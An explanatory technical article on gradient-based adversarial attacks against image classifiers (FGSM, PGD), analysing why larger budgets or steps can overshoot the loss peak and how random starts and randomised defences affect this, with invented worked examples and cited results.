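# Overshoot in gradient-based adversarial attacks and the effect of randomisation

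## Gradient-sign attacks, their budget and their step size

An adversarial attack slightly changes the input of a machine-learning classifier so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Many attacks on image classifiers are gradient-based. The attacker computes the gradient, which describes how the classifier's loss, a number that measures its error, responds to a small change in each pixel. The attacker then changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. But the gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. A long step can overshoot, which means that it passes a region of high loss and ends where the loss is lower and the classifier is right again. As a result, an attacker who is allowed to change an image more may succeed less often. Randomness is relevant to overshoot because attackers often add noise before their first step, and some defenders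 add noise to everything the classifier receives.

### The classifier, the loss and the budget

A classifier takes an input x, such as a list of pixel values, returns a probability for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct class. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. It is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

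An attacker keeps θ fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to x. The result is the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one entry for each coordinate of the input. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, computes all the entries in one run.

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change the input x, because without one an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The attacks discussed here have a budget ε, which is the most that any coordinate may change in either direction. If δ is the whole change, then ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ. The allowed inputs form a box around x with sides of length 2ε. Papers measure pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1, and a budget of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the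 second.

The attacker tries to find the δ inside the box that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y). Finding it exactly is usually computationally infeasible for a deep network, so practical attacks search for an approximate solution.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest such search, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

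x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the attacked input. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. Every coordinate with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by ε, regardless of the gradient's size.

The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near x. Write gᵢ for the i-th entry of the gradient and δᵢ for the change in the i-th coordinate. The loss then rises by roughly the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Each product involves only one coordinate, so the attacker can maximise them separately. The largest value the budget allows is ε|gᵢ|, at δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a budget of 0.1, for example, the changes are +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the predicted rise in loss is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. An image has thousands of coordinates, so changes too small to see can add up to a large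 change in the output.

FGSM finds the worst input in the box exactly for logistic regression, because the classifier is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. In a deep network the loss surface is curved, so the linear prediction gets less accurate farther from the original input. FGSM still made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits at the same budget.

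### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took the same step many times at a smaller size and called the result the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it as projected gradient descent (PGD), which they normally started from a random point in the box:

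xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

In this formula xₜ is the input after t steps and α is the step size, the distance that each coordinate moves in one step. Π is the projection, which takes any point outside the box to the nearest point inside it. Because the region is a box, projection works on one coordinate at a time: a coordinate that has gone past its limit returns to the limit. (The word "descent" is there because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

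The attacker computes a new gradient at each xₜ. The formula in the 2017 preprint uses the gradient at the original x, which looks like a slip. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) use the gradient at the current point in the conference version. An attack that started from x and followed the preprint's formula would repeat one direction until it reached the point that FGSM reaches in a single step.

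Pixel values must also stay within a valid range, and Kurakin and colleagues enforce this range and the budget in one clipping operation. On the 0–255 scale, a pixel with original value x may rise to x + ε or 255, whichever is smaller, and fall to x − ε or 0, whichever is larger. With a budget of 8, a pixel at 250 can take values from 242 to 255. Very dark and very bright pixels therefore can't change by the full ε in both directions.

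Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and PGD starts from the unchanged image. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and projection then holds it at 108. If the gradient turns negative when the pixel is at 106, the next step takes it back to 104. FGSM would have moved the pixel straight to 108 without recomputing the gradient.

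### How FGSM ties the step size to the budget

FGSM has a single setting. Raising ε enlarges the box and lengthens the step at the same time, and the method tests only one point, normally a corner of the box. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) names this as its limitation: a perturbation of fixed size ε leaves many possible attack points inside the box unexplored. PGD has separate settings for the budget, the step size and the number of steps. (With one step, α = ε and no random start, it is FGSM.)

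An attack can succeed while the image is still inside the box. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 4/255 and steps of a quarter of the budget. The median image needed three steps before the network misclassified it. Their algorithm starts from the unchanged image, so for at least half of the images, no pixel had moved by more than three quarters of the budget at the first misclassification.

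Published step sizes vary widely. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses steps of a quarter of the budget on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. The table also includes CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes.

| Attack | Images | Budget (ε) | Step size (α) | Steps | α as a share of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues | MNIST | 0.25 (scale 0–1) | 0.25 | 1 | 100% |
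| Basic iterative method, Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet | 2 to 128 (scale 0–255) | 1 | ε + 4 or 1.25ε, whichever is smaller | 50% down to 0.8% |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 (scale 0–1) | 0.01 | 40 | 3% |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 (scale 0–255) | 2 | 7 | 25% |
| PGD, Durgule | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 and 0.2 (scale 0–1) | 0.025 and 0.05 | 20 | 25% |

Setting α to a fixed share of ε, as Durgule does, restores a weaker form of FGSM's link between step size and budget, so doubling the budget also doubles each step. Kurakin and colleagues kept α at 1 for every budget and used more steps for larger budgets. If an attack weakens at a larger budget, one has to know which rule the experimenter followed before attributing the change to the budget or the step size.

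### White-box attacks, transfer attacks and robust accuracy

The formulas above require the gradient of the classifier under attack, so they assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model and its parameters completely. In a transfer attack, which requires less knowledge of the target, the attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, computes the attacked inputs on it and submits them to the target. This often works because different models tend to make errors on the same attacked inputs.

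Many of the classifiers in these experiments were trained with adversarial training, which attacks the training inputs and teaches the network to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a min-max problem in which the attack searches for the δ with the highest loss and training searches for the θ that minimises that loss. If the training attack is a single large step, the network can learn to resist only that step, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

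The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, which Doldo and colleagues define as the share of images that the classifier labels correctly both unaltered and under every change in the box. Nobody can check every change, so experimenters run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The attack may miss adversarial versions of some of these images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. A better attack gives a lower, more accurate bound.

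Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by at least ten percentage points. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 56.1% under FGSM, but seven steps of PGD lowered it to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%.

Transfer attacks on the same network were weaker. The best one, computed with PGD on a separately trained copy, left accuracy at 64.2%. White-box attackers should always do at least as well, since they can use transfer attacks too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats a black-box attack that beats a gradient-based white-box one as a sign that the gradient is misleading. The MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues include a faint case of this. FGSM on the target's own gradient left accuracy at 95.6%, while FGSM transferred from a network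 of another design left it at 95.4%. The difference is only about 20 of the 10,000 test digits, too few to mean much without other evidence.

### Why the best possible attack never weakens as the budget grows

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack library, says that larger values of ε in FGSM make misclassification more likely. This is guaranteed only for a perfect search.

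True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because the box of changes allowed by a smaller budget lies inside the box allowed by a larger one. For example, if no coordinate of a change exceeds 4, then none exceeds 8, so a budget of 8 allows every change that a budget of 4 does. The highest loss in the larger box is therefore at least as high as in the smaller one, and any adversarial version of an image in the smaller box is also in the larger.

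Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 60% of images at a budget of 4 but on only 50% at a budget of 8. The classifier is the same in both tests, so it has not become more robust. The changes found at 4 are still allowed at 8, so the best possible attack at 8 would fool it on at least 60% of the images. For at least 10% of the images, the attack at 8 therefore missed an adversarial version that the attack at 4 had found. The real number of misses may be much higher.

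Carlini and colleagues make it a standard check that an attack's success never decreases as the allowed distortion increases. If it does, they write, "the attack is likely flawed". They recommend plotting accuracy against budget, since a success rate at one budget cannot show a fall in success. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also prefers these curves to single-budget figures. An attacker can remove the fall by running the attack at several budgets and keeping any change that works, but this only recovers successes already found at the smaller budgets.

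Under their checklist, success should rise "strictly" with the budget, but the argument shows only that it should not fall. Success can stay level, and must do so once it reaches 100%. Small falls can also be noise when the attack starts from a random point, because the result then varies from run to run. The argument also covers both misclassification and loss, but with more than two classes, a correct prediction can have a higher loss than a wrong one. For example, a classifier that gives the correct class 35% and spreads the rest thinly over many others is still right, while one that gives it 45% and another class 55% is wrong, although its loss is lower. An attack that found the highest loss in the box every time could therefore, in principle, miss an error elsewhere in it.

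*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reports accuracy that falls as the attack gets more steps or a larger budget, as it should if the search is sound. Under PGD with 5, 10, 50 and 200 steps, its ImageNet network had accuracies of 48.7%, 43.7%, 42.7% and 42.3%. Raising the budget from 4 to 8 lowered accuracy by more than 25%, and at 16 the attack defeated the network completely. Passing these checks does not prove that an attack is close to the best possible one, because a search can improve steadily with the budget and still miss many adversarial examples.

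### Where randomness can enter

Papers use the word "random" for quite different things in this field, and the attacker controls only some of them.

A random start is noise, usually drawn uniformly from the box, that the attacker adds to x before taking the first gradient. According to Carlini and colleagues, the basic iterative method and PGD are nearly identical apart from the random start. The attacker can repeat the attack from new starting points and keep, for each image, any change that works. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40-step PGD and 90.4% after 20 runs. Further runs may strengthen the attack only slightly. In the 2017 preprint, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. Carlini and colleagues report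 that using at least ten starting points has proved effective.

The attacker can also randomise the step size, as *WITCHcraft* (2019) does in an otherwise ordinary PGD attack. In 40-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, it matched or beat PGD with a fixed step equal to its average step size, except when the steps were very small. Its advantage was clearest when the steps were large.

With input randomisation, the defender's classifier adds noise to each input, or resizes it by a random amount, before classifying it. Attackers may know the distribution of these changes, but they cannot predict or choose the next draw, and a gradient computed under one draw may be wrong for another. Success is therefore measured as an average over draws. The nesting argument still holds for that average, since the larger box contains every perturbation in the smaller one. Attackers can respond by averaging the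 gradient over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). To test whether the randomness is what stops an attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing it to a single draw and attacking again. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working correctly and needs repair before anyone credits the defence.

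## Why a large step can pass the point of highest loss

The loss at the end of an FGSM step can be higher or lower than the loss partway along it, depending on how the gradient changes along the step.

### When a single step finds the highest loss

FGSM maximises the rise in loss that the gradient at x predicts. If the gradient is constant throughout the box, this linear prediction is exact, so FGSM also finds the highest true loss in the box, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*.

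FGSM finds the point of highest loss in the box if each entry of the gradient keeps the same sign throughout the box. The gradient doesn't have to be constant, because FGSM uses only the signs. Moving from any other point in the box to FGSM's corner raises the loss, since each coordinate that changes moves in the direction that increases it. FGSM is therefore exact for logistic regression, even though that model's loss is curved, because the gradient changes in length but is always a positive multiple of the same vector.

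Two measures of local linearity give different results for logistic regression. *SOAR* (2020) describes one that takes the largest error of the linear prediction, and by this measure logistic regression is not perfectly linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point in the box, which equals 1 for logistic regression. Gradient alignment is closer to what a sign attack depends on, but even a cosine near 1 does not guarantee that the smallest gradient entries keep their signs.

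### The curvature term

A better approximation of the loss adds a second-order term:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient at x, and gᵀδ is the linear prediction. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as x changes. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) and *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) both use this expansion. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's version omits the factor ½. This does not affect their conclusion that the linear prediction is more accurate for shorter changes, but using their formula to locate the peak of the loss would place it at half the correct distance.

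For an FGSM step, δ = εs, where s is the vector of gradient signs. The approximate rise in loss is then

ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient. The linear gain grows with ε and the curvature term with ε², so doubling the budget doubles the gain and quadruples the curvature term.

Overshoot is possible in this model only if sᵀHs is negative. The loss then peaks at ε = ‖g‖₁ / |sᵀHs| and returns to its clean value at twice that distance. A weaker gradient or a stronger downward curve brings the peak closer to the original image. If sᵀHs is positive, the loss curves upwards along the attack direction and rises faster than the gradient predicts. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) bounds how much a function can change over a step. The bound has a similar structure, in that its correction to the linear prediction grows with the step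 length multiplied by the curvature relative to the gradient's size.

A step that changes each pixel only slightly can still be long. If all d coordinates move by ε, the Euclidean length of the step is ε√d. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so a step with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) has a length of about 1.74. FGSM moves to a corner of the box of allowed perturbations, which is as far from the centre as the budget allows.

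Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested how much this length matters. They took FGSM perturbations of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 and set varying fractions of the coordinates to zero, which changed the Euclidean length but kept the largest change to any coordinate at ε. Across 512 test images, the error of the linear prediction depended strongly on the length. The error was also much higher for FGSM perturbations than for perturbations with +ε or −ε chosen at random for each coordinate, in both an ordinary network and one trained with PGD.

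The loss therefore seems to curve more along the FGSM direction than along most others. Similarly, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the gradient is partly aligned with the direction in which the loss curves upwards most sharply. On CIFAR-10 the average cosine between the two, ignoring sign, was 0.43 for an ordinary network, while two random directions would give about 0.02. However, upward curvature helps the attacker. These measurements show that the linear prediction is poor in the FGSM direction, but an attack overshoots only when the slope falls along the way.

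### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real network. Let t be the distance that each coordinate has moved along the FGSM direction, in units of 1/255. Suppose the loss rises by

0.5t − 0.05t²

and the classifier changes its answer once the rise reaches 1. The slope at the start is 0.5 and the second derivative is −0.1, which the factor ½ turns into the coefficient −0.05.

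The slope at distance t is 0.5 − 0.1t, so the loss peaks at t = 5, where it has risen by 1.25. The rise equals 1 where t² − 10t + 20 = 0, which gives t = 5 ± √5. The classifier is therefore wrong between about 2.76 and 7.24 and correct outside that range.

| Budget (ε, in 1/255) | Linear gain | Curvature term | Rise in loss | FGSM result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | fails |
| 4 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 | succeeds |
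| 5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 1.25 | succeeds |
| 8 | 4.0 | −3.2 | 0.8 | fails |
| 12 | 6.0 | −7.2 | −1.2 | fails |

FGSM fails with the same loss at budgets of 2 and 8, because the smaller step stops short of the point of highest loss and the larger one goes past it. At a budget of 12, the attack makes the classifier more confident in the correct answer than it was on the clean image, although extrapolating from the gradient at the clean image gives a rise of 6 in the loss.

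Without the factor ½, the curve would be 0.5t − 0.1t². It would peak at t = 2.5 with a rise of only 0.625, less than the rise of 1 the attack needs, which would wrongly suggest that no budget is large enough for the attack to succeed. If the loss curved upwards by the same amount, as 0.5t + 0.05t², the attack would succeed at a distance of about 1.71, which is shorter than the distance of 2 predicted from the gradient alone.

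The example simplifies real losses. Its loss is in arbitrary units, whereas cross-entropy has a natural scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that with two classes, the prediction changes when the cross-entropy loss passes log 2, or about 0.69. Cross-entropy also cannot fall below zero, so a real curve would flatten out as the classifier became certain of the correct class.

A quadratic is a plausible local model of the loss. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one because, in a network that had suffered catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under FGSM changed smoothly at small budgets but went both down and up. The paper also discusses attacked inputs whose loss is lower than that of the clean originals, as at ε = 12 in the table.

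### Repeated steps on the same curve

An iterative attack can turn back after passing the peak, but this helps only if the steps are short enough to land near it. The next table uses the same curve, with the budget fixed at 8 and the attack starting from the unchanged image.

| Step size (α, in 1/255) | Positions visited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then no movement | succeeds from the third step |
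| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 4, 6, … | succeeds from the second step |
| 4 | 0, 4, 8, 4, 8, … | succeeds after an odd number of steps |
| 8 | 0, 8, 0, 8, … | never succeeds |

With steps of 8, the attack first jumps from 0 to 8. The slope there is −0.3, so the next step goes back to the original image, where the slope is again 0.5. The attack alternates between these two points forever. The classifier labels both correctly, so neither taking more steps nor keeping the best point found so far can help.

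With steps of 4, the result depends on which images the attacker checks. The classifier is wrong after nine steps, when the image is at 4, but right after ten, when the image is at 8. An attacker who checks only the final image would report a failure after ten steps, even though the attack succeeded on the first step. Checking the image after every step avoids this error.

With steps of 2, the attack settles into a cycle between 4 and 6. The classifier is wrong at both points, so the attack succeeds even though it cycles. It would fail if the cycle included no point inside the region of high loss.

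Real attacks are less regular than this example because each coordinate has its own gradient sign, and the signs do not all change at once. Some coordinates may move back and forth while others keep going in one direction. Cycles still occur in practice, as the title of the paper by Doldo and colleagues suggests. Adding noise before the first step would change the positions in the table because the attack would no longer start at zero.

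### Where the downturn comes from in a ReLU network

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Singla and colleagues prove that if such a network uses the cross-entropy loss, the Hessian with respect to the input is positive semidefinite, which means that δᵀHδ is never negative. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) proves the same for networks made of convolutional or fully connected layers with ReLU activations. The curvature term in the second-order formula therefore never lowers the loss, which seems to rule out overshoot.

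The results hold "almost everywhere", and the exceptions make overshoot possible. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region its class scores are linear functions of the input. Cross-entropy is a convex function of those scores, so the loss is convex inside each region, and its slope along a straight line never falls there. If the loss is rising at the start of an FGSM step, it therefore keeps rising until the line crosses into another region. At the border some ReLU unit switches on or off, and the slope can drop suddenly.

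One unit is enough to produce overshoot. In another invented example, suppose the loss rises by 0.3t − 0.6 · max(0, t − 5). The second part is zero until t = 5, where a unit switches on and the slope changes from 0.3 to −0.3. With the same threshold of 1, the attack succeeds at t = 4, where the rise is 1.2, and fails at t = 8, where it is 0.6. The second derivative is zero everywhere except at t = 5, so a quadratic model based on the Hessian at the original image would predict a straight line and miss the peak.

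For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure curvature over a finite distance. They compute the gradient at x and at a nearby point, then divide the difference between the gradients by the distance between the points. The curvature coefficient in the worked example is also best read as a summary of how the slope changes over the whole step.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found that FGSM steps cross many linear regions in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They developed an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line passes from one linear region of a network to the next, and applied it to lines between images and their FGSM versions. In one set of normally trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a random line from the same image.

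Crossing a border may not change the gradient much, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the regions along the line. They found an average difference of more than 250%, which they present as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' theory that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too linearly.

The finding is weaker evidence for overshoot, because Sotoudeh and Thakur studied FGSM images that the network misclassified. The attack had therefore succeeded on these lines despite the large changes in gradient. A gradient can grow or change direction considerably along a step without cancelling most of the rise in loss. Their result shows that the gradient at the start is a poor guide to the rest of the step, so overshoot is possible, but it does not show how often overshoot happens.

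A comparison by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues has a similar limit. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD, so for at least 37.8% of the images, the box contained an adversarial version that FGSM missed. Extra training on attacked images greatly reduced the curvature, and the accuracies were then 61.0% and 56.9%. The gap should shrink in this way if curvature makes the single step unreliable. But FGSM can miss an adversarial image by going too far or by going in the wrong direction, and a test at one budget does not distinguish between the two.

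### Other causes of the same symptom

The most direct test for overshoot is to keep the FGSM direction fixed and measure the loss at many distances along it. If the attack has overshot on an image, the classifier is wrong at some shorter distance and right again at the full one. Without clipping, FGSM follows the same line at every budget, so if it fools the classifier on an image at a budget of 4 but not at 8, it has overshot by definition. The loss may still have fallen because of something other than the coordinates that matter most to the attack, and other faults can weaken an attack in ways that look similar in a table of success rates.

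FGSM moves a coordinate by the full ε even when its gradient is almost zero. Such a coordinate adds almost nothing to the linear gain, and its gradient may change sign after a very short distance. Suppose one coordinate moves by u and another by v, and the loss rises by 0.5u + 0.001v − 0.05v². FGSM moves both by the same amount, so the loss follows almost exactly the curve in the worked example, and the attack again succeeds at 4 and fails at 8. Along the first coordinate alone, the loss has no peak, and a move of 8 would raise it by 4.

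The loss along the FGSM line cannot show whether coordinates with tiny gradients cause the attack to fail at the larger budget, because the two curves are nearly identical. The attacker can instead keep the coordinates with the smallest gradients at their original values and move the rest by the full ε. If the attack then works at the larger budget, those coordinates caused the failure. Keeping coordinates fixed also shortens the step, so a fair test needs a control in which the attacker fixes the same number of randomly chosen coordinates.

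As the budget grows, clipping to the valid pixel range stops more pixels at black or white, so the actual change points in a different direction from the sign vector. If the loss were linear, clipping alone could never make a larger budget give a lower loss, because every pixel would still move at least as far as under a smaller budget, in the direction that raises the loss. Clipping can reduce the loss only in combination with curvature, for example by stopping some pixels whose movement had been offsetting a drop in loss caused by others.

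One can test whether clipping causes the drop in success by running the attack without it, which *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* lists as an option, or by using only images in which every pixel can change by ε. If success still falls as ε grows, clipping is not the cause. The clipping explanation is least convincing for MNIST, whose pixels Goodfellow and colleagues describe as essentially binary. A black pixel that the attack would darken stays the same at every ε, while one that it would brighten has almost the whole range available. The clipped attack therefore still follows a nearly straight line as ε grows.

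The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes certain of the correct class. If an entry of the gradient rounds to exactly zero, the attack does not move that coordinate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained their networks in half precision but evaluated them in single precision, because half precision can make a network seem more robust than it is.

In FGSM, a gradient that rounds to zero produces a different pattern from overshoot. FGSM takes its only gradient at the clean image, so an image with a zero gradient resists the attack at every budget, including those at which an overshooting attack would succeed. The fault is harder to diagnose in an iterative attack. A long first step may land where the classifier is very sure of the correct class, and if the gradient there rounds to zero, the attack gets stuck. Counting the zero entries in the gradient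 at each step would reveal the problem. Repeating the attack in higher precision, or with a loss based on the raw class scores, should then restore its success without changing the step size.

Carlini and colleagues' comparison of black-box and white-box attacks is another way to check for misleading gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran a gradient-free attack on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to have low curvature. The network's accuracy was 44.5% under this attack and 41.1% under 100 steps of PGD, so the comparison gave no sign of misleading gradients.

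Very large changes produce images unlike anything the classifier has seen. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that classifiers perform well on naturally occurring data but fail at points that are improbable under it. This would normally cause more errors, but it can also produce correct answers by accident. If a classifier assigns every heavily distorted image to one class, it will be right on 10% of a balanced test set with ten classes. An attack that reduced accuracy to zero at a moderate budget would then seem weaker at a very large one.

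The predicted labels distinguish overshoot from the effect of distance from the data. Far from the data, most attacked images receive one of a few labels, and random noise of the same size also changes many predictions. In overshoot, images from many classes return to their own correct labels, which can happen at budgets where random noise leaves most predictions unchanged.

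## What random noise does to a gradient step

A random start and a randomised classifier both add noise before the attacker computes the gradient. The attacker knows the noise in a random start, but a perturbation against a randomised classifier has to work on noise that the classifier has not yet drawn.

### How a random start shortens an FGSM step

Suppose the attacker draws noise η uniformly from the box, takes one sign step of size α from there, and clips the result to the box. Each coordinate then starts somewhere between −ε and ε and ends at η + α or η − α, or at its limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion calculate the length of the whole change δ in their Lemma 1. For α between 0 and 2ε, its root-mean-square length is

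√(E‖δ‖₂²) = √d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

The average length cannot exceed this value, and it comes very close when the input has many coordinates.

The proof considers one coordinate at a time. If the gradient is positive, the coordinate moves to η + α, which is uniform between α − ε and α + ε. With probability α/(2ε) it passes the upper limit and clipping sets it to ε, which contributes αε/2 to the mean square. The positions inside the limits contribute the integral of x² from α − ε to ε, divided by 2ε, which equals ε²/3 + α²/2 − αε/2 − α³/(6ε). When the two contributions are added, the αε/2 terms cancel, leaving the expression under the root. A negative gradient gives the same result by symmetry.

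FGSM without noise moves every coordinate by ε. With a random start, the root-mean-square change per coordinate rises with the step size α, from 0.58ε at α = 0, where the perturbation is pure noise, to ε at α = 2ε, which is large enough to take every coordinate to its limit from any starting point. At α = 1.25ε, a common choice in training, the change is 0.89ε, or 7.1/255 when ε = 8/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion present the shortening as guaranteed, but their proof assumes that the noise in a coordinate is still uniform once the sign of its gradient is known. That is true only if the sign does not depend on the coordinate's own noise. Suppose the loss has a valley at the original pixel value, so the gradient always points away from it. A step of α = ε then takes every coordinate to ±ε, and the noise does not shorten the step at all. If the loss has a peak there instead, the gradient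 always points back, and the root-mean-square change is 0.58ε rather than the 0.82ε given by the formula. Clipping ensures that the noisy step is never longer than FGSM's. In an image classifier, each gradient entry depends on thousands of pixels, so the noise in one pixel probably has little effect on the sign of its own entry, and the formula should be close.

### Where the shortened step lands

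Part of the length in Lemma 1 is leftover noise, which does nothing for the attack on average. The distance that matters for overshoot is the mean advance along the sign direction. If the noise leaves the gradient signs unchanged, every coordinate tries to advance by α from a starting point that averages zero. Clipping removes some of this. A coordinate passes its limit with probability α/(2ε), and the excess is then uniform between 0 and α, with a mean of α/2. The mean advance is therefore

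α − α²/(4ε)

At α = ε, the average advance is 0.75ε. In the quadratic example, the loss rises by 0.5t − 0.05t² and the attack needs a rise of 1 to succeed. A noiseless step of 8 goes past the peak at 5 and fails with a rise of 0.8. With a random start, the coordinates end at different distances, so t is their average advance. This average is 6 instead of 8, so the loss rises by 1.2 and the attack succeeds. For an image with 3,072 coordinates, the average varies by only about 0.05 between draws, because the noise nearly cancels across so many coordinates.

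The next table gives the result for other step sizes, with a budget of 8. All distances are in units of 1/255.

| Step size (α) | Root-mean-square change per coordinate | Mean advance | Rise in loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.76 | fails |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 1.14 | succeeds |
| 8 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 1.20 | succeeds |
| 10 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1.07 | succeeds |
| 12 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 0.94 | fails |
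| 16 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.80 | fails |

A noiseless step of 6 would land in the same place as the noisy step of 8. The noise helps here only because it shortens the step, which is also how Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain its benefit in training.

The calculation assumes that the loss curves because many coordinates move together. If each coordinate curves separately, the loss penalty depends on the mean square change, which Lemma 1 gives, and not on the square of the mean advance. At α = ε = 8 the linear gain is still 3, but the penalty is 0.05 × 42.7 = 2.1, so the loss rises by only 0.87 and the attack fails. Leftover noise cancels the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian on average, but not the diagonal ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the linear prediction is much worse for FGSM perturbations than for random corners of the box, which suggests that off-diagonal curvature matters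 in real networks. If only the diagonal entries mattered, both kinds of perturbation would have the same error in a quadratic model.

Clipping causes the shortening. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) measured how far the FGSM step moves an image beyond the noise alone, and found that clipping reduces this distance and makes the perturbation more like random noise. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise from a box twice as wide as the budget, takes a full step of ε and does not clip. Its mean advance is ε and its root-mean-square change is about 1.53ε, so its perturbation is longer than FGSM's and can leave the allowed box. N-FGSM still prevented catastrophic overfitting in their training experiments, so noise must do something during training besides shortening the step. Against a fixed classifier with the quadratic loss, N-FGSM would land at 8 on average, as FGSM does.

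A random start can also break the cycle between 0 and 8 that made the iterative attack with steps of 8 fail. After a random start, the first step leaves half the coordinates at 8 and spreads the others evenly between 0 and 8, for an average of 6. The slope there is negative, so the next step moves every coordinate back by 8, to an average of −2. The attack then alternates between 6 and −2 and succeeds on every odd-numbered step. With steps of 4, the randomly started attack produces averages of 3.5, 6, 2, 6, 2 and so on. It succeeds after ten steps and fails after nine, the reverse of the noiseless attack. An experimenter who checks only the last step could mistake this shift in timing for a change in the attack's strength.

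### The average loss of a randomised classifier

A classifier that randomises its input has no single loss at x, because each draw gives a different value. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, describe the attack as stochastic optimisation: the attacker tries to maximise the average loss inside the box but can only sample its gradient. If the classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, the average loss is

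L̄(x) = E[L(x + σz)]

where each entry of z is a standard normal variable. *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (2026) gives its gradient as E[∇L(x + σz)], the average of the gradients at the noisy inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the same exchange of gradient and average to justify EOT, which follows the mean gradient over several draws, for any random transformation the attacker can differentiate.

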